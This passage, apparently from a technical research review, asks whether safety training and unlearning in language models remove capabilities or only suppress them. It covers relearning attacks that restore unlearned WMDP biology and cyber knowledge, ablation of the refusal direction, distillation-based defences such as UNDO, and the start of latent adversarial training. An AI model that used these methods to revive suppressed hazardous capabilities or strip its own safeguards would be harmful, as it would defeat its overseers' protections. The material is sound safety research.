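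The corresponding test on activations has another problem, because Ponkshe and colleagues recorded activations at the last generated token, where Zhang and colleagues found harm harder to detect than at the assistant marker. Ablating the refusal direction is a more direct test because it shows whether refusal depends on that direction.

In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) scored each weight by how much it helped the model produce harmful replies, then zeroed the highest-scoring weights that mattered little for ordinary tasks. Zeroing 0.0005% to 0.001% of the weights (40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion) sharply reduced harmful replies, even when the researchers had disabled refusal. Refusal depended on almost entirely different weights. It was also confined to a narrow band of consecutive layers, while harmful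 generation was spread more widely.

The same study suggests that safety training can reorganize a harmful capability as well as block it. Orgad and colleagues pruned OLMo-3 7B at each stage of its training, allowing a loss of at most 10 percentage points in trivia accuracy. With refusal disabled, pruning reduced the harmfulness of replies by 38.5% after supervised fine-tuning and by 94.1% after DPO. Harmful generation had apparently come to depend on a small set of weights that the model could otherwise do without. This is only one training sequence, and the researchers don't claim to know whether DPO itself was responsible. Training hadn't removed the capability, and even pruning didn't remove all of it, since fine-tuning the pruned models on harmful examples largely restored it.

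## What fast relearning proves about stored knowledge

When Orgad and colleagues fine-tuned their pruned models on harmful examples, most of the harmful replies came back. It is natural to conclude that the weights had held the capability all along. Spelled out, the argument goes:

1. After unlearning, a little further training brings the capability back.
2. That training was too short, or of the wrong kind, to teach the capability to a model that lacked it.
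3. So the weights already held the capability, or most of what the model needed to rebuild it.

The first premise can be measured, and it usually holds for current unlearning methods. The second is much harder to establish. Orgad and colleagues' result does not settle it, because harmful examples can also teach a model to write harmful replies.

### A secret that came back in one step

Rupa and Andy (2026), in *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, trained a transformer with 810,000 weights to complete a prompt with a secret string. They then edited the model until the probability of the secret fell almost to zero. A single gradient step on the secret brought it back above 90%. A linear probe on the edited model still separated the secret from a control string with perfect accuracy.

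Relearning the secret in one step is weak evidence that it had stayed in the weights. That step trained the model on the secret itself, and a model this small, with a vocabulary of 43 characters, might learn a short string almost as fast from scratch. Rupa and Andy didn't give the same training to a model that had never seen the secret. They counted two steps for the unedited model, which still knew the secret, so the measure is too coarse to compare models. The probe result is also weak evidence because, as they acknowledge, a probe with only one memorized string to find can score perfectly just by recognizing its tokens.

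They also fine-tuned the edited model on background text that didn't contain the secret. Over fifty steps, the probability of the secret never rose above 0.3%. So the secret came back only after training that could have taught it.

Researchers can support the second premise either by keeping the answers out of the training data or by giving the same training to a model that never had the capability.

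### Training on some facts and testing on others

Deeb and Roger made a model unlearn a set of facts, retrained it on some of them (T), and tested it on the rest (V). The facts are independent, so learning that Pac-Man came out in 1980 doesn't help a model work out when Juan Carlos became King of Spain. Retraining on T should therefore recover V if unlearning only hid the facts, and hid them all in much the same way, but not if unlearning erased V.

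They used four datasets:

- Years, which asks when major events of the 20th century happened.
- MMLU, the test of general knowledge, which they sorted into ten categories with little in common. Four categories went into T and one into V, and the other five measured what the model should keep.
- WMDP-Deduped, the 785 questions left after they filtered WMDP's 3,260 biology and cybersecurity questions to remove near-duplicates and questions that test a skill.
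- Random Birthdays, which gives random years of birth to invented people. No model could know these, so the researchers first taught them by fine-tuning.

Each dataset had five splits of 157 facts. Four splits, or 628 facts, made up T, and the fifth was V. Deeb and Roger mainly used Llama 3 8B and tested three unlearning methods: RMU, gradient difference (which raises the model's error on the unwanted facts while lowering it on other text), and training on wrong answers. They presented the facts as plain statements for unlearning and as multiple-choice questions for retraining and testing. They tried six learning rates for the retraining and reported the best.

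They measured success by the recovery rate:

$$\text{Recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the unlearned model after retraining on } T}{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the original model after retraining on } T}$$

In these 2024 experiments, the recovery rate was at least 88% for every method on all three datasets of facts from pretraining, as long as unlearning had reduced the model's accuracy on other knowledge by no more than 5%. Correct guesses count towards this rate, so the share of knowledge recovered is lower than the rate suggests, but it is still most of the knowledge. For example, if the original model scored 80%, a rate of 88% would mean a score of 70%, which is about 83% of the way from chance to the original score.

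Even when RMU was applied to the Years dataset strongly enough to cut accuracy on knowledge the model should have kept to 25%, retraining brought accuracy on the forgotten events back to a high level. Weak unlearning therefore doesn't explain the recovery.

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* later applied the same attack to pairs of unlearned models with nearly the same accuracy on the forgotten facts. The models trained with the paper's own unlearning method recovered less. Models with similar accuracy after unlearning can therefore differ in how much knowledge they retain.

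### Facts that are too easy to unlearn

On the birthdays, the recovery rate was still high for RMU but below 35% for the other two methods. Deeb and Roger also retrained a model that had never seen the birthdays, and its best score was 31.2%. Chance is 25%, and the excess is probably due to picking the best of many runs. If the original model knew nearly all the birthdays, a recovery rate below 35% is about what a model that had never learned them would get.

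So gradient difference and training on wrong answers may really have removed the birthdays. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning had added them in a superficial way that was easy to reverse. If so, benchmarks that teach a model invented facts and then test whether it can unlearn them will greatly overstate how well some methods remove knowledge from pretraining. Rupa and Andy found another sign that the two kinds of knowledge differ. They trained a probe on text that the small language model Pythia-70M had memorized in pretraining, and the probe did no better than chance at recognizing a string they had added by fine-tuning.

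(The birthday result is also fragile. An earlier version of the dataset accidentally gave a few people two different birthdays, and with that version retraining did recover the facts.)

Fine-tuned facts aren't always easy to unlearn. Kaleem also used fine-tuning to teach models invented birth cities, and the models that unlearned them with NPO relearned them quickly.

Deeb and Roger then built a harder case in which they knew the facts were still there. They taught the model the birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, until accuracy reached 98%. Then they froze that half and trained the second half to unlearn some of the birthdays and keep others, so the model had to hide particular people's birthdays rather than stop answering all questions about birthdays. Accuracy fell to 35% on the birthdays it was meant to forget and stayed at 82% on the ones it was meant to keep. Retraining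 on some of the hidden birthdays quickly raised accuracy on the other hidden ones to 83%.

This shows the test can find hidden facts even when the hiding is selective. It also makes it somewhat more likely that the low recovery rates in the ordinary birthday experiments reflect real removal. But a low rate can't prove removal, because if training hid each fact in a different place, undoing the hiding for T might not help recover V.

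### Relearning biology from Wikipedia

A relearning attack can use training text even further from the answers. In *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era*, McKinney, Thudi and colleagues (2026) attacked three unlearned versions of Zephyr-7B. Two came from existing methods, RMU and ELM, and the third came from their own method, K-FADE, which takes a few large steps chosen to suppress the unwanted text while changing other outputs as little as possible. All three methods had cut the model's WMDP-Bio score from 64.3% to about 30%.

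The models regained nearly all of their lost performance within 200 training steps. Some of these runs used documents from the unwanted set, which may have taught the model some answers. But the RMU and ELM models also returned to their original scores after training on Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles. At eight passages a step, 200 steps cover only 1,600 passages, which could hardly teach a model enough biology to double its score. K-FADE held up best against Wikitext, but not against harmless papers on virology and biology. Those papers are a less reliable test because they could have taught the model some of the background.

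*Rethinking Benign Relearning* also suggests that relearning mostly undoes suppression. Training on text with the same syntax as the forgotten data restored that data better than training on text about the same topic. If relearning taught the model new content, the topic should have mattered more. The model also recovered the data faster with LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights, than with training that could change the whole model.

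### The same training for a model that never knew

*Spectral Unlearning* (2026) used the other kind of control, a model that had never trained on the unlearned data. The other models unlearned a tenth of a dataset and then trained on a random tenth of what they had unlearned. The paper measured how short an opening a model needed to reproduce the rest of an answer. The control did badly on this measure throughout the same relearning, so the relearning itself taught very little. Models unlearned with RMU rebounded, most sharply under ordinary weight updates. Models unlearned with NPO and the paper's own update rule stayed close to the control.

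Successful removal would slow the rebound in the paper's RMU models, but for a while so would thorough hiding. The paper's explanation is that unlearning moved the activations further, so a short attack may not be long enough to move them back.

### Identical outputs, different weights

Deeb and Roger's test doesn't cover skills, which can't be split into independent facts. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tested two skills by building models that had never had them. (This is a different Lee from the one who studied toxicity in GPT-2.)

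The language experiment used two models with the same architecture and 100 million weights each. The reference model was pretrained on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and the oracle only on the English. In the arithmetic experiment, the models had 300 million weights. The reference model was trained on all four operations and the oracle only on addition and subtraction.

They then used distillation, training the reference model (the student) to reproduce the next-token probabilities of the oracle (the teacher) on text that included both English and Korean. By the end, the difference between their outputs was close to zero, and the reference model predicted Korean about as badly as a model that had never read any. Developers using a practical unlearning method could not aim for a closer match, and a developer who already had an oracle would not need to unlearn anything.

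A second student started from random weights and learned to match the same oracle on the same text.

Finally, Lee and colleagues trained both students and the oracle on the missing skill for 500 steps. They tried ten learning rates and, at each point in training, used the result from the rate that worked best for the attacker. The student that began as the reference model relearned Korean much faster than the oracle learned it, while the student that began with random weights learned it at close to the oracle's speed. The arithmetic results were similar.

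The two students had the same architecture, teacher and training text, and they ended with almost the same outputs, but they started from different weights. The first student's advantage must come from something from the original pretraining that remained in its weights but no longer appeared in its outputs. Training on Korean text during distillation can't explain the advantage, because the random student trained on the same text. The match with the oracle wasn't exact, so a trace of Korean may have survived in the first student's outputs, but it is hard to see how such a small difference could have had such a large effect.

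Rupa and Andy found a similar gap with a probe. They took a tiny model that had memorized nine strings and distilled it towards a teacher that had memorized none. The student's recall fell from 98% to almost zero, and it predicted other text about as well as the teacher. But a probe for memorized strings still reached 92.2% accuracy on the student when tested on strings it hadn't trained on, compared with at most 66.1% on the teacher. This is better evidence than the result with a single secret, because recognizing the tokens of one string wouldn't help the probe with another.

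### Distilling an unlearned model

In practice, a developer has no oracle, but can make an unlearned model whose outputs somewhat resemble an oracle's. Lee and colleagues applied three unlearning methods to their reference models: gradient difference, RMU and MaxEnt, which trains the model to assign equal probability to every token on unwanted text. They then distilled each unlearned model into a student that started with random weights.

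The students relearned much more slowly than their teachers, and some were nearly as slow as the oracle. The weakest result was for RMU on arithmetic. Distillation passes on whatever abilities the teacher's outputs still show, and the RMU teacher was poor to begin with. It got only 62% of additions and subtractions right, against 80% for the MaxEnt teacher, and still got 6.8% of multiplications and divisions right, against 1.3%.

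Distillation may also pass on a teacher's traits through outputs that seem unrelated to them, which is called subliminal learning. Earlier work suggested that this requires the student and teacher to share their initial weights, so a randomly initialized student would be safe. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found that it doesn't require shared initial weights, training data, size or architecture. But those experiments transferred preferences, not unlearned skills. Lee and colleagues' students relearned Korean slowly, which suggests that they picked up little of it from their teacher.

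### UNDO

Distilling into random weights costs about as much as pretraining again. Lee and colleagues therefore proposed UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs), which starts the student from a damaged copy of the unlearned model:

$$\theta_{\text{perturbed}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}} + \alpha\beta N$$

Here $\theta_{\text{suppressed}}$ is the unlearned model's weights, $N$ is random noise of the kind used to initialize a new network, $\alpha$ sets the amount of damage and $\beta$ scales the noise. The copy is undamaged when $\alpha = 0$ and is a new random network when $\alpha = \beta = 1$. For example, if a weight is 0.5 and its noise value is 0.2, then with $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.1$ the weight becomes $0.4 \times 0.5 + 0.06 \times 0.2 = 0.212$.

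The damaged copy is then trained to reproduce the outputs of the undamaged unlearned model. Training stops when the copy regains 95% of that model's performance on the skills it should keep, or after one pass through the pretraining data.

More damage made relearning harder, but repair then took more compute. Lee and colleagues scored robustness from 0, for a model that relearned as fast as one that had only been through unlearning, to 1, for a model that relearned as slowly as the oracle. For Korean, the score rose roughly in line with $\alpha$, and even $\alpha = 0.2$ helped noticeably. For arithmetic, values below 0.55 helped little. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the oracle's robustness with 60% to 80% of the compute needed to train from scratch on perfectly filtered data. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data, whereas perfect filtering requires labels for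 all of it.

The noise mattered much less than $\alpha$, and the method can work with $\beta = 0$, which only shrinks the weights. Shrinking by itself removes nothing, because anyone who knows $\alpha$ could divide every weight by $1 - \alpha$ and recover the unlearned model, apart from rounding errors. The removal must therefore happen during the repair. A plausible explanation is that the damaged network has to rebuild whatever it needs to match the teacher's outputs, and matching them doesn't require the Korean.

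The evidence on a real pretrained model is weaker. Lee and colleagues applied UNDO to Gemma-2-2B after it had unlearned WMDP knowledge, with $\alpha = 0.25$ and no noise. Relearning became harder in every case, but the model's MMLU score was 4.88% lower on average. Other methods achieved a similar balance between robustness and general ability. The researchers suspect they trained the student too little, since they used only 0.015% as much text as Gemma's pretraining data.

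### General skill

A strong model can learn many new things from a few examples, so fast relearning might reflect general skill rather than stored knowledge.

The controls mostly rule out general skill as the explanation for fast relearning. Lee and colleagues' oracle had learned English just as the reference model had, but it learned Korean more slowly. A model also can't use general skill to work out the year in which an invented person was born.

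But the reference model had once learned two languages, and perhaps learning any second language would have made Korean easier for it to learn. To rule this out, Lee and colleagues would have needed a model that had learned and lost a different language, such as Japanese.

*Lost but not erased* (Plantinga, Moore and colleagues, 2026) reports this kind of control on speech recognition models, run to learn why people adopted from abroad as children keep traces of a birth language they can no longer speak. The researchers trained models on German and abruptly switched them to French. Accuracy on German soon fell to 25.9%, about the same as when the researchers shuffled the audio so that it no longer matched the text. After much more training on French, they trained the models on German again and counted the steps to 70% accuracy.

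The models that had started with German needed 14.3% fewer steps than models that had learned only French, and 12.8% fewer than models that had learned English and then French. If the French-only models took 100 steps, the models that had started with English would take about 98 and those that had started with German about 86, so most of the benefit came from having learned German specifically.

The benefit was small, however. The trace was mainly in the lowest layers, which process sound before the model has identified phonemes, and the advantage shrank most when the researchers swapped those layers with the French-only model's. So relearning can be evidence that a model kept a little of what it knew, or most of it. The 14% saving suggests that the models had lost most of their German but kept some early processing that suited it. On the biology test, the model returned to its original score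 after training on 1,600 passages of Wikipedia, which suggests that it had kept most of its biology.

### A nearby starting point

Another objection is that fine-tuning usually changes the weights only a little, so an unlearned model is still close to the original. It may relearn quickly because of that closeness, whether or not it still stores the knowledge.

But being close to the right weights is one way of storing an answer. Suppose that in each of the two imagined worlds, where the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949, the unlearned model lies close to that world's original model, and retraining on unrelated facts brings back that world's date. Then the weights still contain the date, and unlearning hasn't removed it by the mutual-information criterion. The objection would work only if the unlearned model were equally close to both dates. Retraining on unrelated facts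 would then be as likely to produce the wrong date as the right one, which isn't what Deeb and Roger found.

The distance between an unlearned model's weights and the original's isn't a reliable guide to how well it resists relearning. Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) argued that increasing this distance makes the unlearned knowledge harder to recover. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) replies that total distance can't distinguish a change aimed at the unwanted knowledge from random damage. It found that a more reliable predictor of resistance is whether unlearning changes the weights that matter for the unwanted knowledge and spares those that matter for everything else.

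The objection does expose a problem with using relearning speed to measure stored knowledge. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) derives an upper limit on how long unlearning can delay relearning. The limit depends on the model's initial loss and on how unevenly the loss curves in different directions. The proof assumes a convex loss, which neural networks don't have, but relearning in real models probably depends on these factors to some extent. If so, two models could hold the same information and relearn it at different speeds.

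Starting losses vary widely. In Lee and colleagues' language experiment, the reference model's loss on Korean was about 3.5. MaxEnt raised it to 12.4 and gradient difference raised it to 35.1, so a difference in how fast those two models relearn Korean would be poor evidence of which had kept more of it. The two students that matched the oracle are easier to compare because they started with almost the same outputs, and so almost the same loss, though the curvature may still have differed. Deeb and Roger's test avoids most of the problem because it counts the answers that come back, and favourable curvature can't supply an answer that was in neither the weights nor the training data.

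### What comes back

A capability can also return in a different form. *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts* (2024) pruned neurons that carried particular concepts from models trained to pick out names in text, then retrained the models. Retraining restored performance and brought the concepts back, but it also reorganized the representation, and neurons that relearned concepts ended up with a blend of old and new ones. By contrast, Chhabra and colleagues (2025) found that the original attention heads in GPT-2 small returned to their original functions.

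Even with a good control, fast relearning isn't evidence of a wrapper, because the model may have rebuilt the capability from scattered pieces of surviving information. A recovery curve alone can't distinguish this from a capability that survived intact.

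## When fine-tuning creates or overwrites capabilities

Most of the evidence for wrappers comes from training meant to stop a model from doing something, which a small adjustment after an intact capability can achieve. Such an adjustment can't teach a model to do something that none of its existing capabilities comes close to doing. If fine-tuning can teach that, the wrapper account doesn't hold for all fine-tuning.

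*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) describes a case where fine-tuning created a capability. Before training, Qwen3-4B-Instruct failed every attempt at a family of synthetic puzzles. A warm-up reward helped it make some initial progress, but it still solved under 1% of the puzzles for about 450 steps of reinforcement learning. Then it suddenly found the key strategy, and its success rate rose to nearly 100%. We could still call the strategy a wrapper around the model's general skills, but the wrapper would include the part that solves the puzzles, so it would hardly be small.

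Fine-tuning can also overwrite capabilities. Jain and colleagues' compiled counting model lost its original method of counting when it was fine-tuned at a high enough learning rate. But in many of the best-studied cases, fine-tuning neither adds a wrapper around an existing capability nor replaces it.

### A circuit that improved

Prakash, Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, studied how models keep track of objects. A prompt places objects in seven boxes ("The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q") and ends with "Box F contains the". Guessing randomly among the objects would be right 14% of the time. Llama-7B scored 66%, a version fine-tuned on users' conversations scored 67%, and two versions fine-tuned only on arithmetic scored 82%.

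The researchers found 72 attention heads in Llama-7B that were enough to match the whole model's accuracy when every other head's output was replaced with its average. Some of these heads work out where the queried box appears in the list. Others carry that position to the end of the prompt, where a final group uses it to look up the object.

The same 72 heads scored 72% to 73% by themselves in the arithmetic models, which is better than the whole of the original Llama. Random sets of heads scored almost nothing. To account for the full 82%, the researchers had to search the arithmetic models again. They found circuits of 175 heads, which included roughly all the old ones and did the same jobs. (The sizes are approximate, because the search ranks heads without indicating where to stop.)

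They then copied the outputs of the look-up heads from the arithmetic models into the original Llama, which raised its accuracy to the fine-tuned level. This doesn't locate the improvement very well, because the look-up heads carry the answer itself, and copying their outputs also copies the benefit of anything that improved earlier in the circuit. Copying the outputs of the heads that carry the position also helped substantially, which is better evidence that fine-tuning had improved the middle of the circuit.

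Fine-tuning improved the circuit itself, whereas a wrapper would have left the circuit unchanged and corrected its answers afterwards. But this result covers only one task, and the researchers searched only for attention heads and assumed that every MLP layer took part, so they could have missed new computation in the MLPs.

### What post-training keeps and changes

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, compared base and post-trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. They patched activations between true and false statements, such as claims about which country a city is in, to map the layers and token positions that matter for factual knowledge. The maps for Llama's base and instruct versions correlated at 0.98 or higher on all seven datasets. This is weaker evidence that post-training preserves factual knowledge than it seems, because the important positions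 were mainly the subject, the object and the last token, and most models would need those for this task.

Patching activations between the two versions revealed more. Base-model activations almost always worked in the post-trained model, but post-trained activations often failed in the base model. Du and colleagues conclude that post-training keeps the old representations usable and also develops new ones. But the new representations may encode the same facts in a form the base model can't read, so the failed patches don't show that post-training added new facts.

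They also found that a linear probe for truth trained on the base model worked about as well on the instruct model as one trained on the instruct model itself, but the refusal direction had changed a lot.

Feature dictionaries allow a finer comparison. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to express each activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary, and many of those features correspond to recognizable concepts. A crosscoder learns one dictionary for two models. Each feature has one strength for a given text but a separate vector in each model, so researchers can compare the lengths of the two vectors. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026), which adapts the method to narrow fine-tuning, gives the ratio

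$$R_i^{\text{base}} = \frac{\lVert d_i^{\text{base}} \rVert}{\lVert d_i^{\text{base}} \rVert + \lVert d_i^{\text{ft}} \rVert}$$

where $d_i^{\text{base}}$ and $d_i^{\text{ft}}$ are feature $i$'s vectors in the base and fine-tuned models. A value near 0.5 means that the models share the feature, and a value near 0 suggests that fine-tuning created it.

The method can overcount or undercount the features that fine-tuning adds. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) found that with a common training penalty, most features that seemed unique to the chat model were suspect, because the base model may contain the same information, which the dictionary expresses through other features. But *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) points out that standard crosscoders favour shared features, because they learn to reconstruct both models at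 once. A count of shared and new features is therefore poor evidence of how much fine-tuning added.

### Beneath a similarity of 0.96

*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* applied a dictionary made for the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 3 1B to fine-tuned copies of that model. Separate copies learned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, solve mathematics problems, refuse harmful requests or call software tools. In all three layers tested, the copies' activations had a cosine similarity of at least 0.96 with the original model's.

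Two vectors of equal length with a cosine of 0.96 are 16 degrees apart, and the difference between them is 28% as long as either one, so the change is larger than it sounds. Converting the activations into dictionary features lowered the similarity in layer 22 to 0.557 for the sentence task and about 0.71 for mathematics and refusal. (The paper's introduction gives the lowest figure as 0.509.) Activations often have a large component in common, which can keep their cosine high while the more informative parts change. Features also switch on only above a threshold, so a small shift can turn some on and others off.

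The paper argues that fine-tuning is less targeted than the raw activations suggest, because it disturbed features unrelated to the task. For example, 40% of the disrupted features in layer 22 after the sentence task concerned computer code, but that is only four of the ten features counted there. The paper's finding that refusal training acts unusually early also rests on little evidence. It reports 30 early features and 10 late ones, but the analysis yields ten features for each unusual direction of change, so these counts only mean that it found three such directions in layer 7 and one in layer 22.

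The fall in feature similarity to 0.557 is a good reason not to infer from a high cosine that fine-tuning changed little. It isn't evidence that any capability was lost, since features can change without the model getting worse at anything. A random change of the same size might also lower the similarity as much, so the figure should be compared with a noise baseline like the one Altaf used for weights.

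### A security classifier with brittle rules

*Inherited Circuits, Learned Semantics* (Fetterman, 2026) compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct, a model specialized in cybersecurity. Both models judged whether scripts in PowerShell, a language for administering computers, were malicious. The test used 293 pairs of malicious and benign scripts that shared suspicious-looking commands, so the commands alone didn't show which script was malicious.

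Both models relied on the same early attention head and on a group of heads in layer 12. In Foundation-Sec, patching four of the layer-12 heads removed about 81% of the average margin in favour of "malicious". In Llama, the effect was spread over more heads, and a different head was the most important. Fetterman concludes that fine-tuning concentrated and specialized a route that already existed. Foundation-Sec's developers started from the base version of Llama, not Llama-Instruct, and continued pretraining on security texts before instruction tuning. The shared route therefore probably comes from that base model and survived more training than fine-tuning usually involves.

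Specialization made the model more accurate on ordinary scripts (100% against 95.3% in a smaller test) but less robust. Fetterman rewrote malicious scripts that Foundation-Sec had classified correctly, changing how a command was written but not what it did. Foundation-Sec misclassified 19 of the 153 rewritten scripts, while Llama misclassified none. The failures were concentrated in a few kinds of rewriting, each tested on only four to six scripts, so the overall rate doesn't mean much. But Foundation-Sec failed on all four scripts in which Fetterman replaced one command's full name with its standard abbreviation.

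In those failures, the layer-12 heads still carried evidence that the script was malicious, but MLP computation before layer 13 reversed the effect of that evidence. So Foundation-Sec had kept the inherited route but also acquired new associations with particular words, which could turn a correct signal into a wrong answer.

### Does reinforcement learning add capabilities?

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a model attempts problems and a program rewards correct answers. Models solve many more problems on the first try after this training. Researchers disagree about whether the models have learned new ways to reason or have only become more reliable at what they could already do.

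The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

Suppose a base model solves a problem on 2% of attempts. Its pass@1 is then 2%, but its pass@256, the chance that at least one of 256 independent attempts succeeds, is over 99%. If training raises pass@1 to 60%, pass@256 barely changes. A rise in pass@256 therefore suggests that training has enabled the model to solve new problems.

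Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that models trained with reinforcement learning did better than their base models when given one attempt per problem, but worse when given tens or hundreds. This held for mathematics, code and visual reasoning. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion weights scored about 9 points higher than its trained version at 128 attempts. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the result, because when the researchers read the base model's solutions to the 25 hardest grade-school problems it had solved, they found at least one solution with valid reasoning for 24 of them. The base model also assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions, though they checked this on only two problems.

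Later work supports the view that RLVR draws on existing abilities. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) reports that fixing the first two tokens of a base model's response can bring it close to its RL-trained counterpart, much as a few words of apology can make a base model refuse. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) followed OLMo-2-1B through 13 training checkpoints and found that probes for planted reasoning errors got no better. But first-try accuracy rose only from 58.0% to 61.3%, so there was little improvement to explain. Pass@256 also rose, from 94.5% to 96.9%, which is a small expansion of capability by Yue and colleagues' measure.

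The best reply to Yue and colleagues is that average pass@256 can fall even when some problems become newly solvable. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, note that training typically samples eight attempts at each problem. One success in eight suggests that $p$, the model's chance of solving the problem on a single attempt, is around 1/8, which already puts pass@256 at almost 100%. More training on that problem can hardly raise pass@256 but can still make the model's solutions less varied. In their runs, going from 5 to 20 passes through the data raised average pass@1 on two benchmarks only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Some problems that the base model had failed 256 times became solvable, but a larger number stopped being solvable.

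When Chen and colleagues trained a model only on problems it had failed in all eight attempts, its pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. This is a real expansion of capabilities by the usual measure, but it also supports the idea that fine-tuning reuses existing ones. Every sampled attempt had failed, so training could only make wrong solutions less likely, without reinforcing any correct ones. Most of what the model needed to find the new solutions must therefore already have been in its weights.

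Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, report a larger gain. In each of three rounds, they gave the model a teacher's solutions to 20 problems near the limit of its ability and then applied reinforcement learning. Across five models, pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 points, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. Of 538 problems that the original models hadn't solved in 256 attempts, 226 became solvable.

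Because of the teacher's solutions, this isn't evidence about reinforcement learning alone. Some starting scores also look too low. One model had already learned long reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, yet it solved only 15.2% of a standard mathematics set on the first try. Some problems may have been counted as unsolved because answers were cut off or badly formatted. Even without such errors, a model that solves a problem 0.5% of the time has a 28% chance of failing it 256 times in a row.

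Yue and colleagues suggested that RLVR might need interaction over several turns to produce new abilities. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) supports this. Its trained agents stayed ahead of their base models as the number of attempts grew. This held for three training algorithms and several base models. Yue and colleagues had found the opposite for single-turn answers.

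So RLVR often makes existing abilities more reliable and can also bring new tasks within reach. Pass@k doesn't show how much of an ability is new and how much the model assembled from existing parts. Evidence from inside models is limited. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found that ablating a small set of features greatly reduced mathematical accuracy. Injecting those features into the base model recovered only a small part of the gain from training, so the gain didn't come only from a fixed vector that switched on an existing skill. By contrast, *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) found that small models trained on tic-tac-toe mainly got better at using information already in the prompt.

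### Conditions that favour each outcome

The effect of fine-tuning probably depends most on whether the model already has a relevant capability. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) attributes many of the conflicting results on reinforcement learning to differences in how well the base model already suited the task. Training can make a model succeed more often at a task it sometimes solves, but a model that always fails has to find a new way to solve it.

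Novel data makes it easier for fine-tuning to create capabilities. Yue and colleagues found that a model distilled from a stronger model's written reasoning solved more problems than the base model at every number of attempts they tested. The teacher's solutions contain steps that the student might never produce. RLVR can reward only what the model produces, so the model usually needs to succeed occasionally, earn partial credit or get help from a teacher. However, these comparisons change the training method along with the data, so they don't isolate the effect of novelty.

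The amount of data also matters, but its effect isn't proportional. In the Gemma model trained on the sentence task, feature similarity in layer 22 fell to 0.740 after 400 examples, which was more than half of the drop after 2,000.

Longer training can either add capabilities or narrow them. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* found that about 86% of the strengthening of features happened in the first 50 steps, and that short training mainly taught formatting. Another 2,000 steps after an apparent plateau raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8%. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025), success over many attempts fell sharply for the first 160 steps, then slowly rose along with first-try accuracy. In Chen and colleagues' runs, it kept falling. This may be because their model trained on the same set of about 7,500 mathematics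 problems 20 times, while the cross-domain model trained on more varied tasks.

The learning rate is the only one of these conditions that researchers have varied in isolation. They did so mostly in small models, where higher rates did more damage to old capabilities. But a low rate doesn't limit fine-tuning to wrappers. The model that learned the synthetic puzzles was trained at a rate of $5 \times 10^{-7}$, a fortieth of the rate in the Gemma experiments.

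### Is specialization an edit?

Fine-tuning edited the object-tracking circuit rather than adding a wrapper to it, since the heads kept their roles but changed what they compute. This isn't removal, because the model got better at the task and shows no sign of having lost anything the old circuit could do.

The security classifier is harder to categorize. Fine-tuning edited the inherited route by concentrating the work in fewer layer-12 heads, but the computation that reverses the route's signal on certain scripts is closer to a gate. If a linear readout taken before the reversal gives the right verdict on those scripts, the model still has the capability by Jain and colleagues' definition, and fine-tuning has suppressed it for those inputs. Fetterman's results suggest that such a readout would work but don't establish it.

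It is also unclear how lasting these specializations are. An edit to a circuit can be easy to undo, as it was in GPT-2 small, but neither Prakash and colleagues nor Fetterman tried to reverse the changes they found. One could retrain the security model on a few kinds of rewritten script and test it on the others, then do the same with a control model that never had Llama's more general skill.

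## How latent adversarial training works

Ordinary safety training mainly corrects a model when it misbehaves on the training prompts. If a gate already blocks a harmful capability on all of those prompts, the error is close to zero, so training has little effect on the weights that produce the capability. Latent adversarial training (LAT) can restore that effect. An optimizer alters the model's activations until the unwanted behaviour reappears, and training then adjusts the weights so that the model behaves well despite the alteration.

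### Cutting the model in two

In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) split a model (with weights $\theta$) into two parts at one of its layers. The first part, $f_\theta$, turns the text $x$ into activations, and the second, $g_\theta$, turns those activations into probabilities for the output. The model normally computes $g_\theta(f_\theta(x))$. LAT adds a perturbation $\delta$ to the activations before they reach $g_\theta$.

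The inner problem is to find a perturbation that makes the model misbehave:

$$\delta^* = \arg\min_{\lVert \delta \rVert_2 \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x) + \delta),\, \tilde y\big)$$

Here $\tilde y$ is a bad answer, $\mathcal{L}$ is the model's error on it, and $\epsilon$ limits the size of the perturbation. The outer problem is to find weights that give the good answer $y$ anyway:

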